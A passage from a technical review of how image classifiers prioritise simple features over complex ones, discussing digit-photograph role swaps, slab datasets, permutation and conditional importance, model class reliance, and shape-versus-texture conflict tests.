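| Coarse feature alone, always the same label of the pair | 100% | 25% |

For the first rule, the table assumes that the fine feature resolves all the images in a new cell the same way. A PCS of 50% then means that the network gets the familiar cells right and the new ones wrong. Guessing among four labels would give 25%. Neither score is enough alone, because a network that answered "cat" to every 1 would have a perfect AHCA without using the photograph.

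### The results were not mirror images

Du trained a residual convolutional network (ResNet) on each dataset and reports these scores:

| Dataset | Narrows to two labels | Fixes the label | AHCA | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit | Photograph | 93.65% | 49.35% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Photograph | Digit | 0.93% | 99.24% |
| Patch-MNIST | Patch | Digit | 78.05% | 49.96% |
| MNIST-Patch | Digit | Patch | 0.00% | 100.00% |

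When the digit was the coarse feature, the network nearly always chose one of the two labels that the digit allowed. It labeled 99.73% of the test images with a 1 as "automobile" or "cat". When the photograph was the coarse feature, the digit led the network to choose labels outside the pair that the photograph allowed. The digit therefore had priority over the photograph in both arrangements, and the patch had priority over the digit in both.

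The photograph still had a small effect on the CIFAR-MNIST network's answers. If the cells are about equal in size, the network's two scores imply an error rate of at most 0.3% in the familiar cells and at least 1.2% in the new ones. They also imply that most of the errors in the new cells were digits consistent with the photograph. So the photograph changed the answer on roughly 1% of the conflicting images, which is too few to affect the priority order.

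AHCA falls when the network leaves the allowed pair, but also when it stays inside the pair and splits its answers between the two labels. If the patch allows only 0 and 1 and the digit is a 7, for example, some sevens may look more like a 0 and others more like a 1. The lower AHCA for Patch-MNIST therefore does not necessarily mean that the patch had less control than the digit did in MNIST-CIFAR. The share of new-cell images that stay within the pair would measure priority more directly. Du proposes using the split between the two labels to measure how similar classes are. If cats can only be labelled "dog" or "truck", the measure is how often each answer occurs.

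Du draws the MNIST-CIFAR results as a decision tree, with the digit at the first branch and the photograph at the second. The percentages in the tree come from the confusion matrix, so they are good evidence for a priority order but not for a sequential decision inside the network.

### Three features, inverted digits and another architecture

Du also joined a patch, a digit and a photograph in a single dataset. Du reports that the patch narrows the labels first, then the digit, then the photograph, as the priority order from the two-feature experiments predicts. Unlike the separate pairs, this dataset shows all three features competing within one network.

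Two other datasets put the simple feature in the image itself instead of adding a second image. In half-inverted MNIST, the simple feature is the reversal of light and dark in digit images, and in corrupted CIFAR-10 it is the degradation of the photographs. These datasets are somewhat closer to natural data, where a misleading cue is usually part of the picture. Du repeated all these experiments with a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units each. The hierarchical pattern appeared again, but on corrupted CIFAR-10 it was weaker than with the ResNet.

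The corrupted CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret. Fully connected networks are usually poor at classifying photographs, and a network that can't tell the classes apart will spread its answers across the allowed labels even if the corruption has full priority. Corruption may also influence the network less than an attached digit does. Du acknowledges that the extreme hierarchies in the synthetic datasets may be hard to observe in practice. Du presented the work as a poster at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and its table of scores does not include the variation between runs.

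### "Regardless of their actual predictive power"

Du concludes that networks use features in order of complexity, based on their correlation with the training labels but "regardless of their actual predictive power". MNIST-CIFAR appears to support this strongly. The digit has priority even though it alone can give the right label only half the time, while the photograph can give it every time.

But only part of the label can be predicted from either feature. In MNIST-CIFAR, the label specifies whether the image belongs to the pair automobile–cat or the pair dog–truck, and whether it shows a vehicle or an animal. In training, the digit and the photograph each predict the pair perfectly, but only the photograph distinguishes vehicles from animals. In CIFAR-MNIST, both features also predict the pair perfectly, but only the digit distinguishes the labels within it.

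In both cases, the network relied on the digit when the two features were equally predictive, but this does not show that it would rely on a less predictive feature over a more predictive one.

On new photographs, the digit may have been the stronger cue. To work out the pair from the photograph, a network has to tell automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs. Du trained a comparison network on photographs alone, and it got 98.30% right on vehicle versus animal but only 87.75% on the four labels. The difference of 10.55 percentage points comes from images that it put in the right category, vehicle or animal, but the wrong pair. The network trained on MNIST-CIFAR never had to learn these distinctions, because the digit made them unnecessary. Pairing one digit with both vehicles and the other with both animals would match the two cues more evenly, since the network would then only have to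 tell vehicles from animals to use the photograph.

Testing Du's stronger claim requires a simple feature that is wrong more often than the complex one. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) ran such an experiment in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*. Each black-and-white image of 30 by 30 pixels belonged to one of three classes and contained two cues to its class. The simple cue was the arrangement of dots, which were spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in a corner. The complex cue was a set of three symbols, either one plus sign and two crosses, two plus signs and one cross, or three plus signs.

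When both cues always indicated the right class, a network with 100 hidden units scored 97.46% on images with both cues, 96.17% with only the dots and 33.26% with only the symbols, which is chance. Another network, trained on images with only the symbols, reached 100%. The first network therefore lost about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy because it relied on the dots, the slightly weaker cue, and ignored the symbols.

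Wolnitza and Dellen then gave 23% of the images a dot pattern from the wrong class. A network trained on these data scored 85.01% with only the symbols and 77.38% with only the dots, so it had learned to use both. Its accuracy on the mixed data implies that it gave the symbols' label on about 56% of the images with misleading dots. The figure was about 2% for the network trained without misleading dots. How much a network favored the simple cue thus depended strongly on how often that cue was right.

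The amount of training data also matters. Paren gave networks five weak parity features and one strong one. Each weak feature matched the label 60% of the time, so a majority vote among the five would be right about 68% of the time if their errors were independent. The strong feature was always right. With 8,000 training examples, a multilayer perceptron and a Transformer both struggled to use the strong feature once it had ten or more bits, unless the weak features had only two bits each. With the same number of examples but no competing features, both networks could learn a 16-bit parity. Part of the difference may come from the longer inputs, which make the relevant bits harder to find when data are scarce. Still, the result suggests that weak, simple features can keep a network from learning a feature that is always right.

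Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, trained a two-layer network on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. The simpler feature agreed with the label on up to 99% of them and the complex feature on all of them, and the network eventually fitted the complex feature perfectly. Marty and colleagues use description length to quantify the trade-off between complexity, predictive power and amount of data.

### Measuring complexity before the contest

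If researchers call digits simpler than photographs because networks prefer them, then the claim that networks prefer simple features is circular. Du labels digits and patches "simple" and photographs "complex" without measuring the complexity of either. Most readers would agree with the ranking, but Qiu and colleagues object that researchers assemble such datasets ad hoc, which makes claims about the complexity of their features hard to justify.

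The solution is to measure each feature's difficulty on its own before letting the features compete. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, did this with prediction depth. At each layer of a trained network, they classified an image by the majority label of the 29 training images with the nearest activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label no longer changes. They averaged it over each dataset, then paired the datasets and stacked their images to make two-class images in which each half always predicted the label. After training a ResNet-18 on these, they blacked out the top half and measured how often the network still got the label right.

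| Top image (mean depth) | Bottom image (mean depth) | Accuracy with top blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5) | 98.30% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

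With two classes, chance accuracy is 50%. In the first five rows, the network could classify by the bottom image when that image had the lower depth, but did no better than chance when it had the higher depth. For example, the network used clothing images when they were paired with photographs but not when they were paired with digits. Chance accuracy after blacking out the top image shows that the network depended on that image. High accuracy doesn't prove that the network would follow the bottom image if the two images indicated different classes.

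In the last row, the white patch marks one of the two classes of characters. Accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points over four runs. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small difference in depth between the patch and the digits, which let the random starting weights determine which feature the network learned. Du's patches, however, had complete priority over digits. The two patch tasks differ slightly. Du's task has four patches, identified by the position of the white corner, while in Murali and colleagues' task a white square is either present or absent on top of a handwritten character.

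Prediction depth is measured with a trained network, so it reflects difficulty for that kind of network, not absolute complexity. It still avoids the circularity, because the measurement involves no competition between features and the prediction could have failed. Murali and colleagues also ranked most of the datasets by the uncertainty of a group of linear models on each one, and got the same order.

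Wolnitza and Dellen compared training times. A network needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the dots alone and about 849 to learn the symbols alone. With both cues present, training finished after about 46 passes. This suggests that networks prefer the faster cue because learning it removes most of the error before the slower one has had time to develop. The parity experiments go further, because Paren sets the difficulty in advance through the number of bits and can separately add label noise to lower a feature's predictive power, which Du's pictures don't allow.

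### Contrast and input format

Digits and photographs differ in more than complexity. An MNIST digit is a bright shape on an empty background and looks fairly similar to others of its class. Photographs of cats vary in the animal's colour, pose and size, and in the background. Du's patches have high contrast and do not vary. The same priority order could therefore come from a preference for strong, consistent signals, even if complexity had no effect.

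In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) combined ten features (four colours, three shapes and three textures) two at a time into classes, and trained ResNet-18 networks on sets of five classes in which each feature appeared once. They then tested the networks on all 45 combinations and counted how often the networks predicted each feature's class. The networks preferred features that covered more pixels. Exchanging the sizes of the largest and smallest features was enough to reverse these preferences, although the features were otherwise the same. Varying a colour's hue from image to image made the networks prefer it less.

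Du's role swap does not control for signal strength, because the digit stays bright and the photograph stays cluttered in both arrangements. A better control would repeat the swap with the digits dimmed by different amounts. If the network switched to relying on the photograph once the digits were dim enough, the priority order would depend on signal strength as well as on the kind of feature.

Du may also make the digit easier to use by feeding in the two images as separate channels, like the red, green and blue layers of a colour picture. A convolutional network has separate first-layer weights for each channel, so it can pick up the digit without separating it from the photograph. This can't be the whole explanation, because Murali and colleagues stacked their images one above the other and their networks also used the digit.

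Wolnitza and Dellen controlled for contrast and size by using only black and white pixels and giving each cue exactly 27 of them. The network still favoured the dots, so a simple cue can have priority without being brighter or larger. But the symbols appeared at random positions, and a fully connected network has to learn to recognise a symbol separately in each position. Wolff and Wolff used convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image. Such a network would probably learn the symbols much more easily, and might not prioritise the two cues in the same order.

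## Randomising or removing one feature in the input

To find out what a trained network relies on, a researcher can keep its weights fixed and change one feature of its inputs, whereas a role swap compares networks trained on different data. Shah and colleagues replaced the digit in each test image with the digit from another randomly chosen image, but kept the original photograph and label.

### Accuracy, ranking and scores

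Shah and colleagues compare the network's accuracy, AUC and logits before and after randomising. AUC here is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it measures how well the scores rank the images. If the test images are sorted from highest to lowest score for "truck", precision at each point in the list is the share of images so far that show trucks, and recall is the share of all trucks found so far. AUC is 1 if every truck ranks above every car, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random and the classes are the same size.

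If a network relies only on the digit, randomising the digit lowers accuracy and AUC to 0.5, and trucks get car-like logits as often as truck-like ones. Randomising the photograph doesn't change accuracy, AUC or the distribution of logits.

Unchanged logits are stronger evidence that a network ignores a feature than unchanged accuracy or AUC. Under the earlier rule sign(2A + B), randomising B brings some scores closer to zero, but every positive example still ranks above every negative one, so accuracy and AUC stay perfect.

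Even an unchanged distribution of logits can hide some reliance. Suppose a network follows the digit but gives more extreme scores when the photograph is bright, and bright photographs are equally common in both classes. Randomising the photograph then changes many individual scores but not their overall distribution. Comparing each image's score before and after the replacement would reveal this. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, discuss a measure that does so:

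τ′ = ½ · E[(f(x′) − f(x))²],

where f is the model's output, x is an input, x′ is the same input with one feature replaced, and E is the average over inputs and replacements. It is zero only if the output does not depend on the feature.

### Linear features and slabs

Shah and colleagues also built artificial datasets in which they could state each feature's complexity exactly. A linear feature is a number between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut separates the classes. A slab feature is also a number, but the classes alternate over several regions, or slabs, so separating them takes more cuts. Any one of these features is enough to get every label right.

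A standard dataset contains one simple feature and 49 complex ones. Shah and colleagues randomly rotate the data, so each number the network receives is a mixture of all 50 features. The table shows the results for a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units.

| Simple feature | Complex features | AUC, simple feature randomised | AUC, complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49 with five slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
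| Linear | 249 with five slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five slabs | 49 with seven slabs | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Five slabs | 249 with seven slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Shah and colleagues randomise the complex features by replacing all their values with those from a single other example. In about half of the test cases, all 49 or 249 complex features therefore point to the wrong class, but the network still ranks the examples perfectly. In a smaller network with 100 hidden units, the logits don't change either.

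The network ignores the five-slab feature when a linear feature is present, but uses only the five-slab feature when the others have seven slabs. So whether the network uses a feature depends on how simple the competing features are, not only on whether the feature is simple enough to learn. Convolutional and recurrent networks gave the same results, and so did networks with other activation functions, optimisers and forms of regularisation.

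When four standard image classifiers (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) were tested on images that combined a digit with a photograph, randomising the digits shuffled the logits, while randomising the photographs had essentially no effect. Yet GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy in telling cars from trucks using the photographs alone. The photograph was therefore a good cue, but in practice slightly less accurate than the digit, so this dataset doesn't fully separate a preference for simplicity from a preference for accuracy.

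### When the simple feature is less predictive

To separate the two, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy. For 10% of examples, they drew its value from the range −0.1 to 0.1 regardless of the class. The best classifier that uses only this feature gets the other 90% right and guesses on the noisy 10%, so its accuracy is 95%. The dataset also contained seven-slab features that always predicted the class correctly.

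Shah and colleagues trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units, and tuned the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay on validation data. The networks reached only 94.0–94.9% accuracy on test data. Randomising all the slab features left accuracy at 94.1–94.6%, but randomising the linear feature lowered it to about 50%. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100%.

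These results also rule out a more complicated strategy, in which a network follows the linear feature when it is clear and uses the slabs when it is not. That strategy would give 100% accuracy. If the networks got all the clear examples right, their test scores imply that they got only 40–49% of the unclear ones right, which is no better than guessing, so they did not use the slabs for those either.

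The networks may still have been somewhat sensitive to the other features. Their training accuracy was 98.4–99.9%, so they fitted most of the unclear training examples. They probably used the slab values to help memorise these examples, but in a way that didn't work for new ones. Shah and colleagues report accuracies but not logits for this dataset, so the evidence that the networks ignored the slabs is weaker than in the noise-free case.

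This is a stronger preference for the simple feature than Wolnitza and Dellen found with dots and symbols, where misleading dots made the network use the symbols on many images. But the two kinds of noise differ, because misleading dots contradict the label, while an unclear linear value only fails to indicate it.

Shah and colleagues tried two common ways of making networks more reliable, but neither solved the problem. When they averaged the predictions of independently trained networks, the combined prediction still ignored the complex features. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, made the networks somewhat more robust, but only because they combined several simple features when the data contained more than one.

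### Why training leaves the slab weight small

Shah and colleagues prove a version of their result for a simplified dataset in which each input has d numbers. The first is a linear feature equal to the label, −1 or +1. The second is a three-slab feature, with one class at 0 and the other split between −1 and +1. The rest are random noise.

The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer of k units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Training starts from small random weights and adjusts only those from the inputs to the hidden units. The output weights are fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k. The loss is the hinge loss, which penalises examples whose scores are not far enough on the correct side. The number of examples must be at least of the order of d², and d must be larger than roughly √k · log k.

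Under these conditions, a bounded number of gradient steps very likely produces a network that has a very small test error and puts weights on the linear feature roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature. With d = 10,000 inputs, the factor is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Each example changes a weight in proportion to the value of the corresponding input. For the linear feature, examples from both classes change the weight in the same direction, so their contributions add up. For the slab feature, examples at 0 contribute nothing, and those at −1 and +1 nearly cancel out. The slab weights therefore stay close to their small starting values.

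This result explains how a network's output can barely depend on a feature that predicts the label perfectly. The slab weights are small but not zero. The theorem does not cover longer training or training of the output weights, and it depends on the slab feature being symmetric. If more of the split class were at +1 than at −1, the contributions would no longer cancel, and training would initially increase the slab weights.

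The trained networks also had a surprisingly small margin, the distance from the examples to the decision boundary. Earlier theory had shown that gradient descent finds the boundary with the largest margin in linear networks. On the slab data, a classifier that averages all d features has a margin that grows in proportion to √d, but the trained networks' margin did not grow with d. This made them much more vulnerable to small changes in the input than they needed to be.

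### Removing a feature before or after training

Shah and colleagues tested whether the networks had ignored the complex features because they could not learn them. They removed the simple feature from the data and trained new networks on the same number of examples. These networks learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy, so neither the network design nor the amount of data had prevented the original networks from learning them.

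Removing a feature before training produces a different network, so it does not measure what an existing network relies on. Fisher and colleagues call the resulting change in loss "algorithm reliance", since the two networks share only the training method. The two measurements can be very different. Photographs alone were enough to train GoogLeNet, but the network in the earlier test with average digits did little better than guessing when it had only the photographs to use.

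To remove a feature after training, the researcher has to replace it with a neutral value, which can be hard to find. Zero lies in the gap between the classes for a linear feature, but for a five-slab feature it lies in the middle slab, which belongs to one of the two classes. Setting a slab feature to zero would therefore push a network that uses it towards that class. Even a black rectangle in place of a digit may not be neutral, because the network has never seen an image without a digit and may not treat the rectangle as missing information.

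Randomising avoids this problem because every replacement value appeared in training. But it can't show what the network would do if the feature were absent. A network that uses the photograph only when there is no digit would therefore also pass Shah and colleagues' test for exclusive reliance on the digit.

### Combinations that never occur in training

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's loss when a researcher shuffles one feature's values among the examples. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It requires no retraining and works with any kind of model, but it can mislead when features are correlated.

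Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy to make predictions. Shuffling the pregnancy values among the records creates pregnant men, who do not appear in the training data. The measured importance then depends on how the model extrapolates to them.

Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When two of them had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks with 20 hidden units seemed to rely more on these two than on three others with the same weight. The two often ranked above a feature with a 20% larger weight. Linear models still gave the correct ranking, because they apply the same linear rule to the unfamiliar combinations of feature values that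 permutation creates.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated this simulation and found inflated importance for random forests but not for their neural networks, so the size of the problem seems to depend on the network. This fits Hooker and Mentch's observation that networks trained on the same kind of data differ more in their predictions as the inputs move away from that data. This dependence on the network is also a reason to randomise features in several trained networks instead of one.

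Shuffling a variable can produce very large errors when it creates unrealistic combinations of values. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to house prices whose variance was about 84. Shuffling one variable raised the mean squared error by about 220, so the predictions became much worse than guessing the average price for every house. When they allowed only realistic combinations of values, the increase was about 0.72.

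Digits and photographs are an extreme case because they agree in every training image. Randomising one of them creates mismatched images, which are the right ones for testing the priority order. But, as with Li and colleagues' bracket strings, the network may behave differently on ordinary inputs.

The unchanged logits suggest that the network ignores the photograph. Extrapolation errors would normally change the logits, and they are unlikely to cancel out the photograph's effect on every kind of mismatched image. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the network relies on the feature or that it handles the unfamiliar combination badly.

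Shah and colleagues also searched for universal adversarial perturbations, small changes that make a network misclassify many different inputs when added to all of them. On images combining a digit and a photograph, 99.3% of the change fell on the digit's pixels. On the linear and slab datasets, at least 99.6% fell on the simplest feature. This shows that changing the simple feature is by far the easiest way to change the predicted label. It does not prove that the photograph has no influence, because the network might respond only to large changes in the photograph.

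### Restricting the replacements

Conditional permutation is one response to the extrapolation problem. It takes the replacement value only from examples with similar values on the other features. Fisher and colleagues describe the result as a model's reliance on the information in one feature that the others do not provide. For instance, if age and wealth both predict promotion, this measures how much wealth improves the model's predictions among people of the same age.

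Conditional importance can make correlated features look unimportant even when the model uses them heavily. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, show this for a weighted sum of features that each have a variance of 1. If a feature has weight β and correlation ρ with one other feature, its conditional importance is β²(1 − ρ²). This is 19% of its value for independent features when ρ is 0.9, and zero when ρ is 1.

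For digits and photographs, this restriction would make the test useless. A zero could only replace another zero and a car could only replace another car, so the two halves would never conflict. Neither half would appear important, even if the network relied entirely on one of them.

Researchers disagree about which result is correct. Borgonovo and colleagues treat conditional importance as the ground truth in their simulation, where it falls from 0.167 to 0.033 for the two features with a correlation of 0.9. Zhu and Apley think such a fall underestimates the features' importance, because the features' weights in the model have not changed. By contrast, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) criticises ordinary permutation importance because it does not necessarily shrink as two features become redundant.

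Conditional importance measures how much information would be lost without the feature, while ordinary permutation importance measures how the model responds when the feature changes and the others do not. This report defines reliance in the second sense, so conditional importance can't replace the ordinary randomising test.

A compromise between ordinary and conditional permutation is possible. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for measuring importance, presents the two as ends of a family of methods in which the researcher chooses which other features the replacement must match. For digits and photographs, one could match the new photograph to the old one in brightness and contrast but let its class vary. This would keep irrelevant differences from affecting the result while still creating the conflict that the test needs.

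Zhu and Apley propose instead to make many small changes to a feature, each close to real examples, and add up their effects. This works well for features that vary smoothly, but less well for those with a gap between the classes, such as the linear feature, because the data contain no intermediate examples. Hooker and Mentch similarly note that methods that measure the output's sensitivity near the data can miss a feature's large effect if the output changes abruptly at a threshold far from any observed example.

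### Features that back each other up

Testing features one at a time can miss a network's reliance on a group of them. Suppose a network takes a majority vote among three features that each equal the label in training. Randomising any one of them leaves accuracy at 100%, because the other two still form a majority, so single-feature tests would suggest that none of the three matters. Randomising two independently lowers accuracy to 75%, since the network is wrong only when both disagree with the label. Randomising all three lowers it to 50%.

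Shah and colleagues avoid this mistake by randomising all the complex features together. If they had randomised the 49 slab features separately, unchanged accuracy would have been weak evidence that the network ignored them, since a network that used all of them could easily stay accurate without one.

Retraining has the same problem. Suppose a linear model has two features, each with a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Leaving out one feature and retraining increases the mean squared error by only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because the remaining feature predicts most of the missing one. Leaving out both increases it by the variance of their sum, 1 + 1 + 2(0.9) = 3.8, which is 10 times the sum of the two separate increases.

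Hooker and Mentch point out that measuring single features can't reveal their joint importance. They therefore consider removing or permuting pairs of features together, then retraining, the most reliable check they know. To understand one already trained network, the researcher has to skip the retraining and change the features together at test time.

Researchers can't test every combination of features, since fifty features have 1,225 pairs and more than 10^15 subsets. They have to decide which features might substitute for each other and test those together. They know this in advance for artificial data, but in photographs an unlabelled feature may substitute for the removed one without anyone thinking to test it. Researchers who switch off components inside a network face the same difficulty.

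### The range of reliance among accurate models

All these tests describe one model, but other models with the same accuracy may rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues deal with this by defining model class reliance. They first choose a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model with good accuracy. The models in the class whose loss is at most ε higher than that of the reference model form the Rashomon set, named after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature within this set:

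[min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all models f in the Rashomon set,

where MR(f) is the ratio of the loss with the feature scrambled to the original loss. If even the maximum is low, no accurate model in the class needs the feature much. If the minimum is high, every accurate model depends on it.

Fisher and colleagues used this range to study COMPAS, a commercial model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They had its scores but could not inspect the model itself, so they examined other models that predict those scores well, assuming that at least one of them relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. They concluded that race, sex and closely related variables were probably not the main factors in the scores.

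When two features both predict the label perfectly, as the digit and the photograph do in principle, the range for each is as wide as possible, because some accurate models ignore the digit and others depend on it completely. The range shows that the data don't determine which feature a model uses. Randomising one feature in the input tests whether a particular network depends on it.

Finding the range for ordinary neural networks is difficult because it requires searching through all the accurate ones, and Fisher and colleagues left this as an open problem. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists several kinds of model for which researchers can now compute or approximate the set of accurate models, including decision trees and generalised additive models. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents the first such method for computer vision, but only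 for networks that classify images by comparing their parts with learned examples. Training an ordinary network many times is not a substitute, because it may never reach the extremes of the range. For example, to get a network that followed orientation on the diagonal dataset, Scimeca and colleagues had to train on the whole grid.

The range also depends on which models the researcher includes. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares accurate models from one class with accurate models from several classes. One variable had almost no importance or almost the maximum in most of the single-class models, but its importance was between 0.25 and 0.6 on the same scale in many of the models in the mixed set.

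Model class reliance also depends on the tolerance ε, as Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset shows. A model that uses only the noisy linear feature can be at most 95% accurate, so if the set includes only models with at least 99% accuracy, all of them must use the slab features. The trained networks, which were 94.0–94.9% accurate, would be excluded. Model class reliance would then correctly show that accurate prediction requires the slabs, but it would misrepresent what gradient descent had produced.

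## Conflict and suppression tests on natural images

When a digit sits next to a photograph, a researcher can replace either one without changing the other's pixels. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur share the same pixels, so any edit made to test which of them a network uses also changes something else. Shape and texture are the best-known case, and different tests have ranked them in opposite orders for the same network design.

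Texture here means a pattern with roughly the same statistics throughout a region, such as fur or bark. Shape means the contours of an object. Researchers usually consider texture simpler because a network can recognise it from small patches, while an outline requires information from distant parts of the image. Shape can be simpler by other measures. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, for example, it was easier than texture to decode from untrained networks. So a finding that texture has priority over shape supports simplicity bias only if "simple" means "recognisable from a small patch".

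### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the common assumption that convolutional networks recognise objects by their shape. BagNets, which process an image only as a collection of small patches, had already given some reason to doubt this. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an outline, a BagNet's top five predictions out of 1,000 classes included the correct one for 70% of ImageNet test images.

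The researchers first removed texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and edge drawings. Networks recognised these much less well than people did. But the networks had not been trained on drawings, so they might have done poorly because the images were unfamiliar. Conflict images were meant to avoid this problem by looking more like natural photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues made the conflict images with style transfer, which generates an image that matches the content of one picture and the statistics of another picture's surface patterns. Combining a cat with a close-up of elephant skin gives a cat-shaped object with grey, wrinkled skin. A standard ResNet-50 classified this image as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

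The full set drew on 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures from 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and clock. All four networks in the study classified every one of these source pictures correctly. The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of these the two categories were the same, which leaves 1,200 with a conflict. The score is

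shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape is the number of images for which the answer matches the shape, and n_texture is the number for which it matches the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

People saw each image for a fraction of a second and then chose one of the 16 categories. Their shape bias was 95.9%. The networks' shape biases were 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Another group of people still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and choose the texture.

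Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The BagNet with 9-by-9 patches, which can't use outlines, reached only 10% top-five accuracy when trained and tested on the repainted images. So a ResNet-50 can learn to follow shape, and its usual preference for texture depends on the training images.

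Researchers still use conflict images in much the same way. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks mostly follow texture on these images and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape.

### What the conflict images contain

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that style transfer carries over colour and small pieces of shape along with texture. Some of the texture pictures also contain many whole objects. The "bottle" texture, for example, shows many bottles side by side, so a network that recognises a bottle by its neck would count as following texture.

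Style transfer also covers the background, so the texture takes up more area than the object does. One of Geirhos and colleagues' own control experiments supports this objection. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias weakened, even though the objects had lost their inner contours. Geirhos and colleagues consider these images harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less clearly. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), which follows the design of experiments on children more closely, also argues that comparing people and networks requires attention to every detail of the evaluation.

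Burgert and colleagues also object that the people tested answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 categories, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how recognisable the two features are. People asked to name both the shape and the texture in each conflict image got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore be partly due to people being unable to identify the textures. Convolutional networks showed the opposite imbalance. When they could choose any ImageNet class, their top answer matched the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21%.

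Kim and colleagues also found that the shape and texture in conflict images are not fully separate. They compared networks' success on each category of conflict image with their success on silhouettes and edge drawings. Success on the "shape" part correlated with success on edge drawings but hardly with success on silhouettes, so it seems to reflect local contours more than the overall outline. Success on the "texture" part also correlated with these shape measures, which it shouldn't if the texture carried no shape information.

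Another problem is that shape bias depends only on the ratio of correct shape answers to correct texture answers. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gets them right on 80% and 20%. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. When Kim and colleagues reduced the number of bits used to store each weight in ResNets from 32 to 2, accuracy fell but shape bias on the conflict images rose.

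Their last criticism is that the test restricts the labels a network can choose from. If a network ranks "rabbit" first for an image, followed by "cat" and "dog", a test that allows only "cat" and "dog" records its answer as "cat". Restricting the labels raised the share of answers that matched the shape from 4% to 20%, and the share that matched the texture from 21% to 30%. However, the effect on shape bias can be small. For a standard ResNet-50, shape bias was just under 20% with all the labels and 22% with the restricted set. At least in this case, the restriction matters more for judging how well a network recognises either feature than for deciding which one it prefers.

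### One feature per image

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each category has 300 source images. To make a shape image, the researchers cut out the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of several sizes from inside the object and rearranged them, which removed the outline. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

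The score uses the full list of ImageNet classes. If the correct class ranks first among the network's predictions, the image scores 1. If it ranks second it scores 1/2, and if it ranks hundredth, 1/100. A network's sensitivity to shape is the average over the N shape images,

shape sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i,

where r_i is the rank of the correct class for image i. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. Kim and colleagues also report a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, but the separate sensitivities show whether a change in the ratio comes from shape or from texture.

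The table compares these sensitivities with shape bias on the older conflict images, using the restricted labels.

| Network | Shape bias, conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-by-9 patches | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 11.3% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and repainted images | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
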